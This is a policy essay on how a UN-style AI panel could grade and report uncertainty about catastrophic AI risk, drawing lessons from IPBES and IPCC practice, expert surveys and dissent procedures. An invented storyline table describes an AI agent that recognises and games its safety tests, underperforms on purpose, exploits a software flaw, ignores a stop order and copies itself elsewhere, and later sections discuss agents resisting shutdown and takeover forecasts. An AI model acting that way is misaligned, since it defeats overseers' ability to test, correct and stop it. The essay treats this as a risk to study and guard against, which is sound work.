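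The million-species estimate fits the pattern rather well, although critics called it alarmist. By Purvis's account, it rests on several cautious choices, including a species total near the low end of the reasonable range, the lowest of the estimates for insects, and an assumption about undescribed species that probably made them look safer than they are. With 20 million species and 15% for insects, the answer would have been about 3.6 million. Each choice is defensible, but together they leave much more room for error above the headline figure than below it.

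AI experts may not have the same bias. A researcher may be afraid of sounding like science fiction, but alarming results also attract attention and funding. A company may not mind if people think its models are dangerously powerful, though its employees may also have reasons to play risks down. A panel can't correct for a bias without knowing its direction, but it can ask authors to state where they made a cautious choice and what the result would have been without it.

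### Separate grades for mechanism, likelihood and severity

One remedy is to stop grading the whole sentence. A panel could instead give separate grades for how the harm would come about, how likely it is, and how bad it would be:

| Risk | Mechanism | Likelihood | Severity if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI agents | Established but incomplete: tests and incidents show several of the steps | Inconclusive: no cases to count | Inconclusive: it depends on what the agents have access to |
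| A deliberate pandemic with help from AI | Established but incomplete or unresolved: it depends on whether studies of AI's help agree | Inconclusive: few attempts, and unknown intentions | Well established that some pandemics kill millions; inconclusive for an engineered one |

With a single grade, both risks would be "inconclusive", and a reader couldn't tell how they differ. A health minister given three grades can see that the greatest uncertainty about pandemics is over likelihood, and that preparing for one would be useful even if AI never contributed to it.

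The mechanism column is the weak point. A catastrophe usually needs several things to go wrong, and readers may assume that the whole chain is as likely as each step. Suppose a chain has five steps, and each has a 66% chance of happening once the previous one has happened. That is the bottom of the IPBES range for "likely", but the chance of all five happening is 0.66⁵, or about 13%, which is well inside the IPBES range for "unlikely" (below 33%). Other chains may lead to the same harm, which would raise the total probability. A panel should therefore grade the complete mechanism as well as its steps.

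Members may also argue over each of the three grades, which would waste time for most findings. A panel could keep the ordinary four terms for its report as a whole and use the separate grades only for risks where the harm would be very large and there is no record of past cases.

### Storylines

The IPCC eventually found a way to report what it had left out in 2007. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change used storylines, which are coherent accounts of how an event could unfold, with no probability attached. With very high emissions, its likely range for sea level rise by 2100 was 63 centimetres to just over a metre. Because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets, it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres, and it described the processes that could cause one. An engineer designing a flood barrier to last a hundred years can use that information, even though nobody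 can say how likely such a rise is.

An AI panel could do the same for an outcome it can't put a number on. The plot below is invented, but the evidence in it comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's report:

| Step | What supports it | Term |
|---|---|---|
| A company gives an AI agent a long task and wide access to its servers | Agents already use tools and carry out long tasks with little oversight | Well established |
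| The agent passes its safety tests because it recognises them | Models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them, and can underperform on purpose | Established but incomplete |
| It finds an unknown flaw in the company's software | One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Well established that models can do this |
| It ignores an order to stop, and uses the flaw to keep running elsewhere | Laboratory cases of disobedience, but no case of the whole step | Inconclusive |
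| Nobody can stop it before it does damage on a huge scale | No case | Inconclusive |

From a table like this, a regulator can see that a check that doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour, such as a limit on its access, would interrupt the story early. Researchers can see that the fourth step needs work most urgently, since the last step can't happen without it.

A serious objection to storylines is that they make speculation look like evidence. People tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, though every added detail makes it less probable. Here the first three rows have real evidence, and a reader who accepts them is likely to keep accepting the story after the evidence runs out. The United Nations emblem on the cover would make the story more credible still. A journalist could then report that the UN had predicted a runaway AI, and cite the storyline in the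 report as support.

The IPCC also had an advantage that an AI panel lacks. Scientists can reject many ice sheet storylines as impossible by checking them against physics and against collapses in the distant past. An AI storyline only has to be consistent with what future systems might do, which is a much looser test. One person could write dozens that pass, so the panel's choice of which to publish would depend more on its members than on the risk.

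Leaving storylines out can also mislead readers. In 2007 many readers probably took 59 centimetres for the worst case, when it was only the top of the range scientists could model. A panel that publishes only gradable findings about AI would invite the same mistake, and it would have less excuse because it would know about the 2007 case.

On balance, a panel should use storylines, but only a few and under strict rules. It should grade each step separately, draw a line in the table where the evidence stops, and keep storylines out of the headline findings. Beside each storyline, it should print a rival in which the same agent fails its tests or obeys the order to stop, with the evidence for that outcome. Members who find the original storyline far-fetched should choose the rival, since they will look hardest for a good one.

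Even a well-made storyline leaves out the thing that most ministers will ask about first, which is how likely it is.

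## Measuring expert disagreement about catastrophic risk

To report how likely an AI catastrophe is, a panel can ask experts for their estimates and publish the answers. IPBES is less help here than elsewhere because its authors mostly settle their judgements by discussion. Even if they write down their grades beforehand, as its guide suggests, readers see only the grade the team agreed on, so they can't tell whether one author in ten disagreed or nearly half did.

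A survey keeps a record of expert disagreement. For *Expert perspectives on global biodiversity loss and its drivers and impacts*, Isbell, Balvanera and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,331 biodiversity experts in 113 countries, asking them to focus on the species and the type of ecosystem they knew best. For the effects of biodiversity loss, they collected lower and upper bounds as well as estimates, according to The Jena Experiment's *New publication from Isbell et al. in Front Ecol Environ* (2022).

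Women and experts from the Global South, both under-represented in biodiversity science, gave higher estimates of biodiversity loss and its impacts. They also put less emphasis on creating new protected areas. Isbell and colleagues suggest this may be partly because these experts disproportionately study the most threatened species and habitats. If so, a panel without them would probably underestimate the loss, but one made up mostly of them might overestimate it.

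The same problem affects surveys about AI. People who work on catastrophic risk may know of evidence that others have missed, or they may have chosen the field because they were already worried. A panel can't easily tell which, so it should publish who answered and break the results down by field and region.

### How structured elicitation works

An ordinary survey records the opinions people already have. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect numerical judgements and the reasons for them, and it gives people a chance to improve their estimates before anyone publishes them. It usually goes like this:

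1. The organisers write a question with only one reasonable meaning. "Will AI be catastrophic?" won't do. "Will AI cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive, within a period of five years, before the end of 2050?" is much better.
2. Each expert answers privately and writes down reasons.
3. The organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
4. The experts discuss them, mainly to find out whether they read the question differently or whether somebody has evidence that the others lack.
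5. Each expert answers again in private, so that nobody has to back down in front of colleagues.
6. The organisers score the experts on other questions whose answers are already known or soon will be.

The question is easy to get wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*, it had to revise its first report because of an error over one question. For that question, panellists had to predict what other panellists would think, which is different from giving the probability of an event. Someone who gives a scenario a 20% chance may expect that, when the time comes, the share of panellists who say it happened will be close to 0% or close to 100%, not 20%.

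The *Delphi* method does all this in writing over several anonymous rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used it with 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In the second and third rounds, they saw histograms of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons for them, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

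The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator encourages them to challenge each other but doesn't ask them to agree, because the organisers combine the final estimates arithmetically.

Both methods usually give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Suppose an expert gives ten ranges and is 90% sure of each. About nine should contain the true value, and if only four do, the expert is overconfident. Very wide ranges would nearly always contain the true value but provide little information, so Cooke's method also rewards narrow ones. An expert's weight is the product of the scores for accuracy and narrowness, and experts who fall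 below a minimum for accuracy get no weight.

A panel could easily write test questions about AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Weights based on such questions would therefore favour the AI experts.

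Experts who accurately predict how fast AI improves could still be wrong about whether people will keep control of it, so they are not necessarily better at judging catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier work, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments but disagreed about extinction, so short-term scores might not distinguish well between the two groups. A panel should use test questions to show its members how overconfident they are, and publish their unweighted answers on catastrophe.

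### Two attempts to bring the camps together

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar describes the design). Participants made forecasts in four stages and had incentives to share their best arguments.

Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of the century at 12%, and of extinction at 3%. The median superforecaster put them at 2.1% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's view.

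In April and May 2023, the institute tested whether the two sides disagreed because they hadn't taken each other's arguments seriously enough. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" domain experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

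The two groups still barely changed their forecasts. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a permanent collapse) fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4, so persuasion does not explain the whole fall.

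The group was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the concerned participants. The gap of about 20 percentage points therefore doesn't measure how divided AI researchers were in 2023. The project is better evidence that hours of well-informed argument may not close such a gap, so an AI panel shouldn't plan its timetable as if another meeting will produce agreement.

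### The estimates from 2026

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members about catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results for slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The overall figures are in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also has forecasts from four AI models. Every row below covers nearly the same event, in which AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

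| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimate of 5% for 2100 is less than half the 12% from the 2022 tournament. The two groups had different members, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

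The AI models' forecasts may deserve some weight, since one model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. But the models also disagree, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). They learned from much of the same human writing, so their four forecasts are not independent.

Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% if organisations and governments carried on as usual, some 70 times LEAP's 0.3%. This gap may overstate how much more alarmed they were, because Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion *or* did comparable damage to something like democracy. They also reported the mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reported the median.

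LEAP's results show how much the threshold matters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 2% chance that AI will cause the death of a tenth of humanity by then. A journalist could cite the same survey to report that experts think an AI disaster is likely or that they think it is very unlikely.

Saeri and colleagues also caution that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. The experts' estimates differed most on the probability of catastrophe, and the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" this disagreement.

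### Paul Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training AI models from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By a takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as one person trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

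A week later, Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

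Some of the gap between this 10% for one year and LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 comes from the question rather than from disagreement, because a takeover that killed few people would count for Christiano but not for LEAP. Some may also come from timing, because LEAP's survey closed in June. Christiano told Patel that the risk had gone from hypothetical to "pretty severe", and Constantin reports that one reason was the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. LEAP's experts might give higher figures now, although they don't seem to change their minds quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 74% of the participants who rated AI's likely impact on a ten-point scale twice, nine months apart, moved by no more than a point.

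Christiano and LEAP's experts also seem to have a real disagreement about more than speed. If nearly all of Christiano's 10% comes from the one in three chance of superintelligence, he must think superintelligence would bring roughly a 30% chance of a takeover. This is a rough calculation, because the one in three assumes that nobody slows down. LEAP's median expert gave a catastrophe only a 1% chance by 2030 and 10% by 2100, even when told to assume rapid progress. So if Christiano convinced LEAP's experts that superintelligence was close, many of them might still expect people to cope with it.

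Christiano is well informed and has thought about the subject for years, and others share his level of concern. Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). A panel shouldn't treat either of them as representative of the field, but it also shouldn't report only a median that hides their views.

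### Forty experts and three averages

Suppose forty experts, as many as there are on the UN AI Panel, answer the question about the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050. In this invented example, 25 say 1%, ten say 10% and five say 50%. There are at least three ways to turn this into one number:

- The *median* is the middle answer when all forty are in order, which is 1%.
- The *plain mean* adds up the answers and divides by forty: (25 × 1% + 10 × 10% + 5 × 50%) ÷ 40, or about 9.4%.
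- The *geometric mean of odds* first turns each probability into odds. A 1% chance is odds of 1/99, 10% is 1/9 and 50% is 1. Multiplying all forty odds together and taking the fortieth root gives about 0.0327, which is a probability of 3.2%.

The highest figure is more than nine times the lowest, although nobody disagrees about the data. Nobody on the panel believes the risk is 3.2% or 9.4%, and 15 of its 40 members think it is at least ten times the median.

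The averages also respond differently when a few people change their minds:

| Answers | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% | 3.2% | 9.4% |
| The five highest say 90% instead of 50% | 1% | 4.1% | 14.4% |
| One of the lowest says one in a million | 1% | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Six members move from 1% to 10% | 10% | 4.5% | 10.7% |

The median does not depend on how worried the most worried members are, but it would rise tenfold if six members moved to the more worried camp. Whoever appoints the panel could produce the same rise by choosing six different people. The mean depends heavily on the five highest answers, which make up two thirds of the total. One very confident optimist can lower the geometric mean of odds by a fifth.

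A minister who needs a single figure for a cost-benefit calculation, and who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, should use the plain mean. Most ministers, though, only need to know whether the risk is high enough to justify a particular measure. A safety rule that is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.5% is justified under all forty estimates, while a more expensive rule that requires a risk above 5% is justified under 15. One skeptic in the 2023 collaboration argued that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. A panel whose members all think that way can agree on what to do while still disagreeing about the probability.

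The panel should therefore print the camps and leave averages to a technical annex, with the method named. For example:

*In March 2027 forty experts privately estimated the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, within a period of five years, before the end of 2050. Twenty-five said about 1%, ten about 10% and five about 50%. Two had moved to a lower group after discussion and one to a higher group. The groups mostly agreed about how capable AI will become. They disagreed about whether developers will be able to control it, and whether governments would step in after a smaller disaster. These figures record what the experts believe and are not measured frequencies.*

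If some members refuse to give a number, the panel should report how many refused and why. Members' actual answers won't divide neatly into three groups, so the panel should plot every estimate as a dot on a chart rather than assign members to groups.

### Are the numbers made up?

Many people think that panels shouldn't publish probabilities of catastrophe. In *The problem with P(doom)* (short for "probability of doom"), Harford (2026) asks sarcastically why not "just make up a number" when the question is so complicated. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 30% chance of rain by counting how often it rained on days with that forecast, but nobody can check a probability of human extinction this way. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions, so their record doesn't settle whether their extinction forecasts are reliable.

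People also drop the qualifications from numbers when they repeat them. Christiano gave only a rough size for the risk, nearer to 10% than to 1%, but the headline on Constantin's article put it at "about 10%". More people would repeat a figure from a UN report, and it would look more scientific.

But leaving the numbers out doesn't remove the guesswork. In 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they'd had in mind. They had all approved the phrase, but their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. Similarly, until Christiano put a number on his "high risk", an audience could have taken it to mean anything from 5% to nearly certain.

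Numbers also make it possible to catch contradictions. LEAP asks about catastrophes from AI and from any cause. Someone who gives 5% for AI and 3% for all causes has made a mistake, which the organisers can point out. If the same person had called the AI risk "significant" and the total risk "moderate", nobody could have identified the mistake.

Given this objection, a panel should not present the figures as measurements, but it should still report them rather than use words instead. It should round them heavily, because the difference between 1% and 10% may be meaningful, but the difference between 9% and 10% almost certainly isn't. It should also report them separately from its confidence terms, since a claim can be "inconclusive" even if most experts put its probability near 1%.

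### Finding the questions that divide the camps

Knowing what would bring the camps closer is more useful than knowing that they disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for *cruxes*, questions that will be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change how likely people think a catastrophe is by 2100. They asked participants how likely each answer was, and how likely they would think a catastrophe was if that answer proved correct.

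In a hypothetical case, two panel members estimate the probability that, by 2030, independent evaluators will find an AI agent that can copy itself to outside computers and resist attempts to shut it down. One says 10% and the other says 1%.

| | Member at 10% | Member at 1% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the risk now | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| Chance that evaluators find such an agent | 60% | 10% | |
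| Estimate of the risk if they do | 14% | 5.5% | 8.5 points |
| Estimate of the risk if they don't | 4% | 0.5% | 3.5 points |

Each member's figures are consistent. For the more worried member, 60% of 14% plus 40% of 4% is 10%. The gap shrinks whatever the evaluators find, so this is a good crux.

The question can narrow the gap between the two members because they disagree about what the evaluators will find. If both gave the same chance of a yes, each member's estimate after the answer would, on average, equal today's estimate, so the gap could not be expected to shrink. A panel that wants to reduce disagreement among its members should therefore start with questions whose answers they predict differently. Questions whose answers they predict alike can still be worth asking, because the answer may move everyone's estimate in the same direction.

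Real cruxes have been much weaker than this one. One of the best that Rosenberg and colleagues found was the very similar question of whether METR or a comparable group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to reduce a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. The skeptics generally wanted actual demonstrations of harmful behaviour or of lethal technologies, while the concerned group would learn more from progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Popular topics such as the near-term economic effects of AI hardly mattered to either group.

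More of the disagreement was about the long term. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the skeptics. They also started from different assumptions, which no test result due by 2030 will settle. Skeptics tended to think the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

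An AI panel can look for better cruxes than these. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a method in which experts map a branching set of questions, each of which changes the probability of the next. A panel could ask every member for two or three such questions with their estimate, and pick the ones whose answers would change the most members' estimates. It should ask about government responses as well as technology, because some of LEAP's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

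An easier step would be to question the 22 people from 2023 again. The skeptics among them said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds. The 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face roughly fits what the METR question described, so asking them now would show whether they have changed their estimates as they said they would.

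## Agreeing the text and recording dissent

A survey can record a different answer from each expert, but a report needs one text, so somebody has to decide what to state and what happens to dissenting views. At IPBES, governments decide this for the summary for policymakers, and the authors decide it for the chapters.

### How governments approve a summary

Delegates go through the draft summary line by line in a working group. The assessment's co-chairs and coordinating lead authors sit on the podium, explain the evidence and advise whether a proposed rewording still fits it. The plenary then approves the text by consensus, so one government can hold up a sentence by continuing to object. According to the IPBES guide, observers may attend these sessions but journalists may not.

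Governments accept the chapters without debating each line, but the authors edit them afterwards to match the changes that governments made to the summary.

Authors sometimes refuse wording that governments request. When governments met in Manchester in February 2026 to approve the business assessment, one delegation wanted the summary to include technology *transfer* among the things that create new opportunities for businesses. Another wanted it to state that financial institutions can move money out of harmful activities "at any stage". *IPBES 12 Highlights* (Bansard, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the authors rejected both requests for lack of evidence.

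When authors reject a claim, delegates can sometimes agree on broader wording. The authors objected that nothing in the assessment showed that citizen science creates business opportunities. Many governments still wanted to mention citizen science, so delegates added a broader sentence about civil society producing data, for example through "citizen-based approaches".

Governments also improved the text. Delegates pointed out that few policymakers would understand "potentially disappeared fraction of species", so the term was moved to a footnote with a definition. One delegate doubted the figures for Indigenous lands under threat from industrial development. The authors stood by them but added "approximately" and "nearly", because there are only a few studies.

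The authors can usually keep unsupported claims out of the summary, but they can't stop a determined government from removing a supported one.

### How the subsidy figures lost their sectors

The draft of the second key message gave figures for public subsidies that drive nature's decline, with examples from agriculture, fossil fuels and other sectors. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 February 2026* (2026), one delegate asked for newer figures from a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report that came out after the authors had finished the assessment. Some delegations were wary of numbers that weren't in the chapters. Others suggested deleting the sector figures to simplify the message.

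By Friday the authors had a compromise. The key message would give UNEP's new totals, and the sector figures would go into a longer background message called A3. When the working group reached A3, some delegations asked to delete the sector figures from it too. According to Bansard and colleagues, others replied that they had agreed to take the figures out of the key message only because A3 would include them.

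On Saturday evening the authors offered to name the sectors without the amounts. One member still objected to naming any sector, and proposed putting the details in chapter 5 with a footnote pointing there. A small group met to settle the matter, and the approved text closely follows the member's proposal.

The table compares this passage and two related ones with the approved text, IPBES's *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* (2026) on business and biodiversity.

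| Subject | During the negotiations | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in which businesses operate | "Not compatible" with a just and sustainable future | "Not always compatible" with one |
| Harmful subsidies by sector | Amounts for particular sectors | "Considerable differences between business sectors", with a footnote |
| Subsidies that distort trade | Have "significant repercussions for developing countries" | "Can have important economic repercussions for all countries, especially for developing countries" |

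Vaguer wording can be more accurate. The summary notes that some sustainable practices are profitable under present conditions, so "not always" is fair. The sentence on trade had combined findings from two chapters, one of which covered "low income and poorly resourced producers" rather than developing countries as such.

The loss of the sector figures is harder to defend. Delegates reasonably worried about the late UNEP data, but the same worry applied equally to the totals, which stayed in with the grade "well established". The summary reports that $7.3 trillion of public and private money went into activities that harmed nature in 2023, about 33 times the $220 billion that helped it. Public subsidies made up $2.4 trillion of the $7.3 trillion. A finance minister who wants to cut those subsidies needs to know which industries receive them, and the summary leaves that out.

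The footnote was of limited use at first. It refers readers to UNEP's own report and to a section of chapter 5, but the full assessment was not due for some months. In *IPBES*, an article for Carbon Brief, Dwyer, Dunne and Keating (2026) listed fossil-fuel extraction, mining, deforestation and large-scale meat farming and fishing right after the totals, although governments had kept that list out of the same passage in the summary. They also report that the summary names agriculture, energy and mining elsewhere as sectors with relatively high direct impacts, so governments were willing to name these industries, but not beside the totals.

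Bansard and colleagues don't identify the member that objected. *Biodiversity for profit at IPBES 12*, an article in the student newspaper The Oxford Blue, blames petrostates for trying to dilute or remove references to oil and gas, but that is weak evidence about who blocked this passage. A government can apparently remove a finding from an IPBES summary without the public learning which government did it.

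### What approval gains and what it costs

On the Sunday, the plenary approved the summary without further comment. The Democratic Republic of the Congo called it "almost perfect", and the African Group called the assessment a "critical tool", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. A government that has agreed to every line can't easily disown the result. *Governmental approval*, a chapter on the IPCC's approval process, describes a general expectation that nobody in the UN climate negotiations will question approved statements.

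Governments can agree to a text without using it. At the same plenary, the Latin American and Caribbean Group described getting governments to take up assessments as one of IPBES's "greatest challenges" and asked for shorter summaries in simpler language. Governments are partly responsible for the length. The planned limit for the business summary was 8,500 words, but the draft in Manchester had about 14,000, and the authors said that edits in response to governments' comments had added to it.

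Approval also took most of a week, and one session ran past eleven at night. The Democratic Republic of the Congo complained that some sessions were only in English. When the plenary approved the summary, only the key messages were available in all the official UN languages. A small delegation working late in its third language will struggle to defend a sentence against a large delegation with lawyers, so it may stay silent even when it disagrees.

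John Houghton, a former leader of the IPCC's scientific work, wrote in 2007 that governments had made no changes to its summaries "for political or ideological reasons". *Governmental approval* reports that social scientists increasingly dispute this. The week in Manchester supports their view, at least for IPBES, because the late data can't explain why the sectors were cut but the totals were kept.

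### Two meanings of consensus

Under the procedures that IPBES adopted in 2015, governments reach "consensus" when they have agreed on every line of a summary, but consensus among authors, according to a footnote, "does not imply a single view" and can include a range of views based on the evidence.

Authors must therefore record views that they can't reconcile with the consensus but that are still scientifically, technically or socioeconomically valid. They should set out the arguments for competing views that have significant support, and discuss what minority opinions imply for decisions. If significant scientific differences remain at the end, the review editors must make sure an annex describes them. Even a technical paper, which governments don't approve, may include governments' differing views in a footnote.

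The rules for summaries have no such provision. A government that wanted the sector figures could accept the text without them or hold up the whole summary, but it could not approve the summary and have its objection printed beside the disputed sentence. The meeting report is a poor substitute. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had asked for its complaint about English-only sessions to go into that report, found it missing from the draft, and had to ask again.

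As a result, readers are most likely to find dissent in the chapters and annexes, which fewer officials read.

IPBES has often avoided this problem by classifying views instead of choosing between them. Its framework puts "biodiversity and ecosystems" and "Mother Earth" under one heading, and its values typology covers both people who care about fish as income and people who regard fish as kin. Everybody can approve a text like that, but they still disagree, and a reader may not notice that the categories lead to different decisions. Classifying views also doesn't help when one side wants a number left out.

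The panel can instead report a disagreement as a finding, saying who holds each view and why. A minister can then see which advice may change with new evidence and which depends on a judgement that scientists can't make for other people.

Recording dissent has risks. An industry that wants to delay regulation can quote the minority and ignore everyone else, and printing one dissenter beside one defender makes the field look evenly split. Agreed statements also carry more weight than a map of opinions, which matters when a finding is secure. A panel can reduce these risks by printing how many members hold each view and by holding dissenters to the same standard of evidence as the majority. It shouldn't map disagreements that hardly exist.

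### Dissent in the two AI reports

The UN AI Panel had full discretion over its preliminary report and needed no approval from the UN. In the disclaimer, the members affirm "their broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", presumably meaning "unanimous" where they wrote "unilateral". The executive summary doesn't attribute a different view to any member or group of members. The table of contents lists a section on evidence gaps, but no section or annex for dissent.

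The chair of the International AI Safety Report has the final word, but an adviser has dissented in print. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that Ireland's representative on the expert advisory panel recorded a concern that the general tone of the 2024 interim edition was "excessively negative".

So the report with the more powerful chair has the clearer example of dissent. Readers can also see from a published objection that advisers were free to object, which they can't see from a general disclaimer. But this objection is about tone and doesn't single out a finding, so nobody can check whether the representative was right, or work out what a less negative report would have concluded about, say, biological weapons.

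### The Carnegie and Oxford proposals

Both AI reports leave governments out of the final decision on the text. Two proposals written before the UN AI Panel existed would have given governments more say.

Pouget and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, after a workshop with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in July 2024. They argued that no single process could be fast, rigorous and politically accepted all at once, and proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, as at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a yearly one on the risks of advanced AI and keep editorial control, with a host such as the OECD or the International Science Council. The two groups could share advisers and hold joint events, but neither would wait for the other. (They describe IPBES approval as typically less detailed than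 the IPCC's, which fits neither IPBES's rules nor the week in Manchester.)

The UN then did roughly what they had advised against. They had warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might dilute the content on risk and still lack the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The Safety Report is continuing, so there are now two reports led by independent experts and none that governments approve.

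That may matter less than they feared. A text that takes several years to negotiate would suit only slower-moving subjects, such as which countries have computing power or which languages AI systems handle badly. Pouget and colleagues also describe a lighter model, the UN's scientific committee on radiation. Governments supply data and review the committee's drafts but don't approve them, and the General Assembly passes resolutions acknowledging its reports. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and AI is not. Still, the UN AI Panel already has something close to it, and a resolution acknowledging the panel's report wouldn't slow the report down.

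The Oxford proposal seeks governments' approval without giving each of them a veto. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggest a council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly for three years. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report by consensus and include "all credible positions" on an issue. Any state on the council could then add a dissenting footnote. The council would need a two-thirds majority to change the experts' wording, or to approve the report if it couldn't reach consensus.

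If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes. Under this rule, the member that objected in Manchester to naming sectors would have had to persuade 26 others. Otherwise, it could only have added a footnote that named it as the author. This seems a clear improvement on IPBES's procedure.

The proposal has two weaknesses. Fourteen states could block approval of the report, which would give a medium-sized bloc bargaining power. And 27 states could overrule the experts on a finding that the evidence supports, because Morse and colleagues don't require amendments to fit the evidence. The council could fix the second weakness by letting the experts print their original sentence beside any amended one.

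### Four ways to settle a text

| Design | Who controls the wording | What happens to disagreement | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Every government, because each can withhold consent | Delegates negotiate until nobody objects | Supported findings disappear |
| Expert consensus | The members together | Members soften the wording or rely on a disclaimer | Readers can't see who disagrees about what |
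| Chair's discretion | The chair | The chair decides how to describe it | The report depends on one person's judgement |
| Majority text with signed minority statements | Most of the members | Readers see both views beside the finding | Members stop looking for common ground |

Government approval wins more commitment than the other methods, and it would be worth using for a report meant to support a treaty. For a yearly report on AI, it would be slow and would give governments with large AI industries a chance to remove whatever embarrassed them, as someone did with the subsidies.

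Letting the chair decide the text is the fastest method, and one editor can produce a more coherent text than forty. It suits a short brief after an incident. It would be a poor choice for the UN AI Panel's main report, because Yoshua Bengio already has the final word on the Safety Report, and a government that distrusts one chair's judgement should be able to find a second opinion.

Seeking expert consensus works well where experts agree, for instance, that AI systems perform worse in languages with little training data. On catastrophic risk, where they disagree, it encourages members to look for a sentence vague enough for everyone to accept, such as "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

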